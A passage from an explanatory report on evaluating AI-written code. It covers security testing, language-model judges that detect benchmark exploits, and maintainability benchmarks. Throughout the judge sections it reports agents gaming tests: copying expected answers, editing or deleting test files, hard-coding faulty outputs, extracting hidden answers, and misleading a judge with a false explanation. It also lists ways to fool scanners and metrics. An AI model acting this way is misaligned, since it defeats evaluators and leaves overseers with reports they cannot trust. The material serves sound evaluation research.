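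**Static analysis** inspects code without running it, usually by searching for known dangerous patterns. A scanner might warn whenever text from a visitor becomes part of a file path. It would flag the download function, but it might also flag the repaired version if its rules did not cover the new check. It could miss the flaw if the program built the path in another file. Von Arx and colleagues add that a scanner's accuracy depends on the programming language and framework, and that many scanners are paid services whose rules keep changing, which makes scores hard to reproduce.

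**Fuzzing** runs a program on many random or altered inputs and checks for crashes and other signs of trouble. It can find inputs that no expert thought of, but it needs a way to recognise harm. The download function does not crash when it serves the wrong file, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would miss the vulnerability. It would need a rule such as "every opened file lies inside the folder", as in property-based testing. A fuzzer also needs useful inputs. If it chose characters uniformly from the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard, only about one name in 857,000 would begin with `../`. Fuzzers therefore often start from valid examples or a list of suspicious fragments.

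**Language models** can review code without tests or prepared rules, but they miss many vulnerabilities. For Appen's *Security Benchmark*, two experts independently searched 41 test programs and a third settled their disagreements, which produced a list of 141 vulnerabilities. The best of 21 models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4% of them. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* also takes false alarms into account. Its top-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 3 hours 39 minutes to complete the benchmark and cost $55.98. At such prices, a model could review the finalists of a search, but reviewing every candidate would be too expensive. The next section discusses how far to trust a model's verdict on code.

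### Why surviving the attacks proves little

A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives every exploit in a set may still be vulnerable to others. The share of programs that survive is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure. When von Arx and colleagues generated new exploits for BaxBench's scenarios, this bound fell because the new exploits broke programs that had survived the experts' exploits.

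Suppose that 80% of the working candidates in a search are vulnerable, roughly as in the first SusVibes results, and that the attacks catch 90% of those. Out of 100 working candidates, 20 secure and 8 vulnerable ones survive. A survivor picked at random still has a 29% chance of being vulnerable. The chance could be higher if the search optimises for speed, because a program without security checks may run faster.

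An attack can also fail without reaching the code it was meant to test. In Farinha's experiment, BaxBench could not complete its security tests on 10 of the 28 programs written with the manual's requirements, compared with 5 of those written without guidance. Some programs rejected inputs that the exploits needed to start. Such a program may be secure, or it may be vulnerable to the same attack with slightly different inputs. The evaluator should record the result as unknown rather than as a pass.

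### Optimising a scanner's warning count

Static analysis is fast and produces a number, so it is tempting to have a search minimise the number of warnings. There are several ways to lower that number without making a program safer:

- **Delete features.** An empty program produces no warnings. GenProg's repairs showed how readily a search deletes code when the tests allow it.
- **Hide the pattern.** If the scanner looks for visitors' text in a call to `open`, a candidate can pass the text through enough other functions that the scanner loses track of it.
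- **Silence the scanner.** Many scanners let programmers mark a line to be ignored. This is useful for false alarms, but a candidate can mark every line.
- **Merge the warnings.** If ten functions each build a file path unsafely, moving that code into one shared function may turn ten warnings into one. The program is just as vulnerable.

Functional tests prevent the first of these, at least for the features they cover, and the evaluator can remove the markers before it runs the scanner. The other two are harder to prevent because they can look like ordinary changes to the code. It is safer to leave the number of warnings out of the score. The search can instead show the warnings to the language model as feedback, or use them to decide which candidates need further attacks.

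### Placing security in the objective

Security requirements work best as pass/fail gates, so that extra speed cannot make up for a vulnerability. The gate for the download function would include the path traversal test. Until some candidate resists every attack, the search can give partial credit for the share of attacks a candidate resists. Only candidates that already pass the functional tests should get this credit, since a program that does nothing resists every attack.

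The gate also needs tests of legitimate but unusual requests, such as a file in a subfolder or a name with two dots in the middle. Otherwise the search may select a crude defence that blocks real users. Farinha's results suggest including rules, such as the minimum password length, in the task and choosing test values that obey them.

The attacks in the gate influence the search, so candidates can adapt to them. A program might block `../` at the start of a name and still allow it later in the name. A second set of attacks should therefore stay hidden until the search ends. It should include new variants of the gate's attacks and attacks on other types of weakness. If a hidden attack succeeds, it can join the gate for the next search, but somebody then has to write a new hidden attack to replace it. Public vulnerability fixes are a convenient source of attacks, although the results with Opus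 5 show that a model may already have learned the answers.

The evaluator should report the severity of remaining weaknesses separately from their number. Suppose one program has a single flaw that lets anyone read every customer's records, while another has three flaws that each reveal which version of the software it runs. Counting flaws would rank the first program higher. A weighted total would rank the second higher if the weights were right, but it would still treat some number of minor flaws as equal to a serious one. If the evaluator instead lists each flaw's type, what an attacker could gain from it and who could reach it, the people who will run the program can weigh the flaws themselves.

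## EvilGenie: language models as judges of code

A language model that can find vulnerabilities by reading a program can also judge whether the program really does its task. The model's verdict can be part of a candidate's score, a gate, or a warning for a person to follow up.

### What a judge can look at

| Form | What the judge does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates one candidate, for example from 1 to 10 | A 7 may not mean the same for two very different programs |
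| Comparison | Picks the better of two candidates | The better one may still be wrong |
| Checklist | Answers set questions, such as whether the code reads the test file | Misses whatever nobody listed |
| Inspection of the record | Reads the code and the log of how an agent produced it | Logs are long and can contain misleading explanations |

Evaluators often combine these forms, for instance by giving the judge a checklist to apply to the record. A model that can process images can also judge screenshots of an interface in these ways.

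A judge can notice things that tests do not measure. For example, anyone who read the code would spot a lookup table written to pass a sorting test. The record of a model's actions can also reveal problems that the code does not show. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of a project to see how its developers had fixed the bug o3 was working on. A copied patch can be correct, so no test would reject it, but it is still an exploit on a benchmark because the score should show whether the model can fix bugs itself.

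### EvilGenie's tasks and detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, first released November 2025, revised May 2026) tests how well judges detect exploits, using a benchmark that makes exploits easy. The benchmark contains 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each problem, an agent has ten minutes and a folder with four files: the problem, a template for the solution, test cases with their expected answers, and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read and change all four, so it can copy the answers into its program, write a program that looks them up in the file, or alter the tests.

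The benchmark has three detectors:

1. **Held-out tests.** The researchers keep back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one is suspicious.
2. **Edit detection.** A check flags any change to the test files, including deletion.
3. **A judge.** A language model reads the problem and the final program, but not the tests or the record. It classifies the program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

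A heuristic here is a shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the problem. One program that Claude Code wrote used brute force for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count heuristics as exploits, because a heuristic may be an agent's best effort. But in a program search, a heuristic that passes the tests is still a false accept.

Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning that their tests reject some correct answers or break the problem's own rules. In one of them, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a correct answer. For one input, every pair whose second number is 1 meets the condition, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1.

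Three commercial agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) attempted every problem. They used exploits in 5 of 435 submissions on the unambiguous problems and in 9 of 27 on the ambiguous ones. Besides rejecting good programs, unfair tests therefore seem to favor exploits, because a search can select only exploits when an honest solution cannot pass.

### What the detectors caught

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed the held-out tests, because those tests came from the same weak collection as the visible ones.

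Edit detection mostly flagged harmless behaviour. Gemini CLI deleted the test files several times after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. It once changed the test script and removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this as an exploit, although the program also passed the original script.

The researchers then ran several language models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. These are some of the results:

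| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous | Missed exploits, unambiguous | False alarms, ambiguous | Missed exploits, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems, when it mistook a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter for a heuristic. It missed no known exploits on those problems, but this is weak evidence. Only 12 of the 308 submissions were exploits, and the agents' reported rates imply that about four were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch all four about one time in 16. The researchers also only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so they may have missed some exploits.

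Both exploits that GPT-5 missed involved the problem abc397_d, which asks for two positive integers. A faulty test expects the answer 3 and 0 for the input 27, and the agents added special code to produce it. Gabor and colleagues counted this as an exploit because the agents had prioritized passing the tests over following the problem. The judge hadn't seen the tests, so the special code may have looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call the case debatable and say their instructions to the judge did not anticipate it.

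### Weaker results on SWE-bench

Contest programs are short, and their problem statements are usually precise. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) also tested judges on larger projects. They changed the tests of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, a changed test might require 5. Any program that passes violates the description, so every pass counts as an exploit and nobody needs to label the results by hand.

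The judges caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Part of this gap may come from the definition of an exploit. Gabor and colleagues note that many of the agents had corrected a wrong test, which is arguably what a programmer should do, although the instructions forbade it.

Other misses were plain errors. One Django task was to replace the outdated option `db` with `database`. The changed test required `db` to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, the judge, accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required.

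False alarms also matter when exploits are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs contained exploits. METR's judge missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of legitimate runs. If those rates applied to all 789 runs, the judge would flag 15 real exploits and about 35 legitimate runs. A benchmark would need a person to review the flags. A program search can often discard the flagged candidates and generate more, but if the judge keeps flagging one legitimate style of program, this will steer the search away from that style.

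### Removing exploits before they become parents

A judge that reads only the winner of a search may find that most late candidates descend from the same exploit. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a system that checks earlier:

1. A coding agent improves an existing program.
2. The evaluator scores the result.
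3. A second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator.
4. If it finds no exploit, the program joins the pool from which the search picks its next parents.

AlphaEvolve's critique agent, by contrast, reviews the setup before any candidates exist.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem from Google's AlphaEvolve tutorial, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each run had the same budget of text. Some runs also let agents look up earlier attempts. The table shows the best valid score from two runs of each version:

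| Model writing the programs | Access to earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best with detection | Best without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without detection, the top scores with GPT-5.2 Codex were above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 before reporting the results in the last column. They write that detection helped the stronger model, but in these figures the version with detection never beat the version without it. Reviewing the code uses part of the budget, so the search produces fewer candidates. With only two runs per version, the differences could also be chance. They report no human check of the flags, so the number of exploits the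 second agent missed is unknown.

A simple calculation would have caught the absurd scores. The total area of the circles cannot exceed 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator can reject anything higher with almost no computation. The judge is then needed only to detect fake scores below that limit, such as 2.65.

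### NIST's review of past evaluations

CAISI also used judges to search the logs of evaluations it had already run. Hamin and Edelman report how often a model succeeded through an exploit:

| Benchmark | Exploit | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for specific tests | 0.2% |
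| CVE-Bench (attacks on known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server some other way | 4.8% |

People confirmed each of these successes, but the judges may have missed others. Failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench, some models edited the test files, which had no effect because the evaluator restores the files before running them.

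CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains the method. Three models read each log along with a checklist, the original score and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence in any exploit it finds from 1 to 10, and the tool reports cases that average at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the judges became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution, and that examples of what not to flag also helped. A search for a new algorithm has no intended solution, so whoever runs it would have to describe which shortcuts are acceptable.

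CAISI also found that some of its own rules had been unclear. On CVE-Bench, it had not told the models that they had to use the vulnerability named in the task. It added this requirement to the instructions, with a warning that any other attack will count as a failure. Clearer rules reduced the judges' false alarms. NIST's *Background* argues that a result can be invalid even if the model broke no stated rule, because validity depends on what the evaluator intended to measure.

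### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once a judge has found an exploit, the evaluator still has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four legitimately, fails two and exploits four. It scores 40% if exploits count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% if the evaluator discards the four exploited tasks.

This choice dominated METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

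| Treatment of exploits | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected exploits more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

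METR's standard rule counts exploits as failures, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the exploits instead removes data on long tasks, which are already scarce. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five would take a person 16 hours or more. A program search has an easier choice because it can reject the exploit, repair the evaluator and run the search again. It should still report how many candidates it rejected, because a high number suggests that other exploits got through.

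### What selection does to a judge

Selection magnifies a judge's errors just as it does a test suite's. Suppose a judge catches five out of six exploits, and a search produces 20 different ones. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is 1 − (5/6)^20, or about 97%.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team was searching for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model, which is a language model trained to output a score, estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that the reward model labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the team's collection filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, which proved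 more resilient. One possible reason is that an oddity shared by two answers can inflate both scores but gives neither an advantage in a comparison. Samvelyan gives no figures for the improvement.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a system that generated programming puzzles and used a second model to label the skills each puzzle required. The generator began adding comments that described its simple code as needing advanced skills, and the labelling model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. Removing comments and explanations would probably also have helped with the "backward compatibility" excuse, though a judge sometimes needs them to understand unusual code.

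### The best-of-n curve

The classic measurement of this effect used ordinary text rather than code. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. For each prompt, a language model wrote n answers and a smaller reward model, acting as judge, picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. As n grew, the quality of the chosen answer, as scored by the large reward model, first rose and then fell.

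The true gain R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how strongly the search selects, and α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would be:

| Answers per prompt (n) | True gain (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data both improved the true quality of the chosen answers.

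Random errors in the judge cannot explain the fall in quality. If true quality and the judge's errors both follow normal distributions with equal variance, a score 2 points above average predicts a true quality 1 point above average. A higher score therefore still predicts a better answer, although the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once they become very long.

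*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. A formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well. That square root rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over this range, which suggests that extra training data brings smaller and smaller improvements. Neither experiment shows how many candidates a judge of code can safely choose from.

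### Order, length and other biases

Judges of code have biases that a search could exploit. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested judges on code generation, code repair and test generation. Cues in the prompt, such as the order of the candidates, the length of the text and claims about who wrote the code, strongly affected their verdicts even when the code was the same. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that judges can also favour programs that resemble their own output. This matters when the same model writes and judges the candidates.

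The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the candidates' positions. A candidate wins if the judge prefers it both times, and the evaluator records a tie if the judge picks whichever comes first. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) instead had judges assess each solution alone, which avoids order bias and may reduce length bias. But scoring solutions alone loses the resilience that Samvelyan's team found in comparisons.

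Length bias is harder to remove, because a longer program may handle more cases. In an evolutionary search, even a slight preference for length can add up over generations. An engineer can test for this bias by adding useless but harmless code to a program and checking whether its score rises.

### Calibration and fresh judges

To calibrate a judge, people label a sample of candidates and compare their labels with its verdicts. CAISI started with deliberately suspicious judges, reviewed what they flagged, and used disagreements between the judges to clarify the checklist. It also kept the human labels to test later versions. In a program search, part of the sample should come from the highest-scoring candidates, because a judge that is accurate on typical programs may fail on the ones the search selects.

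The sample also has to contain enough exploits. A judge would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. Few searches produce that many distinct exploits, so engineers may need to plant some, as ImpossibleBench does with its contradictory tests.

Updating the judge during a search can help, but it does not replace an audit. Gao and colleagues recommend regularly collecting new human judgments and training a new reward model on them. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

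The final audit therefore needs a judge that has never influenced the search, preferably from a different developer and with different instructions. It should read the finalists and a random sample of early candidates that the original judge approved. If it rejects a much larger share of the finalists than of the early candidates, the search has probably learned to exploit the original judge. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because Iyengar found that many wrong answers fool most judges at once. A person still needs to read the program that the search recommends.

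## Maintainability: merge decisions and repeated changes

A search may recommend a program that works but would be hard to change. Maintainability depends on how much work later changes take and how likely they are to break something that used to work. A test runs one version of a program, so it cannot measure either. An evaluator can ask experienced developers to judge the code, measure the work and breakage that some trial changes cause, or rely on simpler signs such as the program's length.

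### One rule in one place or five

The bus company from the earlier example charges a reduced fare from age 65. Suppose program A puts this rule in one function, which the ticket machines, website, phone app, refund desk and annual passes all use. Program B repeats the condition `age >= 65` in all five places. Both programs charge every passenger the same fare, so no test of their output can distinguish them.

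When the company raises the age to 67, A needs one edit and B needs five. If a programmer has a 95% chance of finding and correctly changing each copy, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If one edit goes wrong, a passenger aged 66 might pay one fare on the website and another at the machine.

A different change could favour B. If the company lowers the age to 60 for annual passes only, B still needs one edit, while A's function must first be changed to distinguish annual passes from the other things it prices. Maintainability therefore depends on which changes people will want, so an evaluator has to use either guesses about those changes or examples from a project's history.

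### METR's first review: 15 patches

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a human review of the same patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

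METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks. They judged whether the project could merge it, meaning accept it into the main version, without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready, including the four that had passed every test:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few new tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
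| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One of the four patches added a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji. The function gave the right results, but the agent had written new code to count characters when the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks on the inputs. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the patch. The average for the four was 26 minutes, about a third of the average time the original tasks had taken, though METR calls these estimates very rough.

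The sample is small, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR also did not put the developers' own patches through the same review, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed.

### METR's second review: would maintainers merge it?

The second study, METR (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for these projects, and they did not know which patches came from people.

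The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted scores averaged 35 points below. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%. Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the agents' patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR cautions against treating this as a fair comparison, because human developers had usually revised their patches after feedback, while the agents had one attempt.

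The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so some of this variation may reflect how strict those reviewers are. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same task again.

The study assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 failing patches and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more unfair tests, but it looked at tasks that a strong model often failed.

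Other conditions may have made the maintainers too strict or too lenient. They could not run the usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and some may have recognised the human patches. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, the one problem that all four passing patches had in the first study.

### Wrong behaviour and poor quality

Maintainers may reject a patch because it is hard to maintain or because it does not work. METR asked the maintainers whether they rejected each patch mainly because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

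Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures concerned only code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

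An evaluator should record each reason for rejecting a patch separately, because different reasons call for different fixes. If a patch doesn't solve the problem, the evaluator needs a better test, which later patches must pass. If a patch works but ignores the project's conventions, a clearer prompt or a formatting tool may be enough. Neither fix helps with code that follows every convention but will be hard to change, and a reviewer can only predict that difficulty.

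### Making agents extend their own code

An evaluator can measure maintainability, rather than predict it, by requiring repeated changes to the same code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then must extend its own code to meet a new requirement at each later stage. It starts every stage without the earlier conversation, so its only record of its previous work is the code.

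One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Also search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code.
4. Add more precise selection rules and automatic fixes.
5. Add three more programming languages.

The requirements describe only what the program should do, and the tests are hidden from the agent. The agent therefore chooses its own design and has to keep working with it in later stages. If it scatters Python-specific code through its first version, it will have to rewrite much of that code at the second and fifth stages.

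None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. This measure includes all tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without those earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across the models, the pass rate on the main requirements alone fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

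### Measuring how the code deteriorates

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two properties of the code at each stage. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in already complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is 1 for a function with no decisions and goes up by one with each `if`.

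Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose one function has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. Eight smaller functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total mass is 320, and erosion is 160/320, or 0.5.

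Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, but the last version read seven options by hand, with two nearly identical blocks of code for each.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

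| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The comparison is only approximate because the agents' programs were new and grew by a whole feature at each stage, while many of the GitHub projects were mature. Agents may also have written some of the GitHub projects' recent code.

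### Do early choices cause later failures?

The later stages may be harder, so the falling success rates do not show that bad design caused the failures. If erosion made a program harder to extend, more eroded programs should fail more often at the next stage. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how several measures correlated with the next stage's pass rate and cost. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

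| Measure of the current program | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |

Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next change succeeded and only a weak one with its cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, but programs also get longer in later stages, so these correlations may partly reflect the difficulty of those stages.

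In an experiment with a similar result, researchers prompted agents to avoid large functions, deep nesting and needless checks. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models given these instructions, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The cleaner code may still suit people better, but the experiment did not test this.

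*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from human-written code instead. It uses 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, and the versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. One agent compares the current code with the tests of the later version and writes up to five requirements. A second agent implements them, and the agents repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

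Each round's result a is 0 if the program passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the later human version, and −1 if it passes none. The overall score is a weighted average,

(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where N is the number of rounds and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1 they tie at 0.6. With γ = 2 the second gets about 0.73 and wins. Chen and colleagues reason that good early design makes late progress easier. But an agent that merely starts slowly also gains from this weighting, so the score mixes maintainability with programming skill.

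Their clearest result concerns regressions, changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them on more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the hardest requirements remain until the end, in which case the early code would not be at fault.

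### The same change on two versions

A fairer test gives the same agent the same change to make in two versions of a program. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks:

1. They removed the bodies of the functions involved in each task, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote the missing code. Its version had to pass the tests for existing behaviour but still fail the tests for the new issue.
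3. An agent using the same model then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human version.

The success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71.7% to 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code on SWE-bench Pro. On average, the success rate fell more on refactoring tasks, which restructure existing code, than on bug fixes.

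Each agent tried each version only once, so luck decided some outcomes. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. It was the human version in 64% of these cases, compared with about half expected by luck alone. This is the best evidence here that how someone writes a working function affects whether the next change succeeds.

Patel and colleagues found that the clearest differences were in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the existing tests had not covered. Complexity and length were mostly not the reason. Some of what looks like poor maintainability may therefore be wrong or changed behaviour that only the next change reveals. Another possible explanation is that the model saw the project's real fix in training, which would make that fix easier to apply to the original code.

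### Cheap signals and how to satisfy them

A search cannot afford repeated changes for thousands of candidates, so it is likely to use measures that take seconds. All of these have weaknesses:

| Signal | How a candidate can satisfy it without becoming easier to change |
|---|---|
| Low complexity | Cut a long function into pieces that make sense only together |
| Little duplication | Alter each copy slightly, or merge code that should stay separate |
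| Dependency rules | Pass the forbidden information through a third module |
| Small changes | Put unrelated features in the same file |
| Few lines | Pack several steps into each line |
| Review checklist | Add documentation and tests that say and check very little |

This can easily happen with the erosion measure. In the earlier example, splitting the large function into two with complexities of 8 and 9 lowers erosion from 0.5 to zero. If the split is arbitrary, a programmer has to read two functions to understand one calculation.

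Different tools can also give conflicting results. Chen and colleagues compared successful agent code with human code. For 15 of 20 models, the agent code scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks coding conventions. For all 20, it scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. A search that used only Pylint might reward neatly formatted code that is more complicated than it needs to be.

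*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ten applications the researchers built with Cursor, an AI code editor. The applications averaged about 17,000 lines of code and scored 91% in manual tests of their features. Two analysis tools reported 1,305 and 3,193 design problems, but only 133 appeared on both lists. The researchers also had to remove 1,612 false alarms by hand from one tool's results. A search that eliminated every warning from one tool could leave most of the other tool's warnings in place.

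Orlanski and colleagues compared the complexity, duplication and length of code with the success and cost of an agent's next change, and Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison. Neither study measured how long people needed to make changes or how many defects users later reported. Orlanski and colleagues cite older research that links poor code structure in human projects with slower changes and higher maintenance costs. METR's checklist is closer to a measure of human effort because it includes repair times, but those are reviewers' guesses about 15 patches.

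### Sensors in practice

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how one developer rebuilt a company dashboard with coding agents and used automatic checks, called sensors, to give the agents feedback. Fast checks ran while an agent worked, and slower reviews of the whole program ran from time to time.

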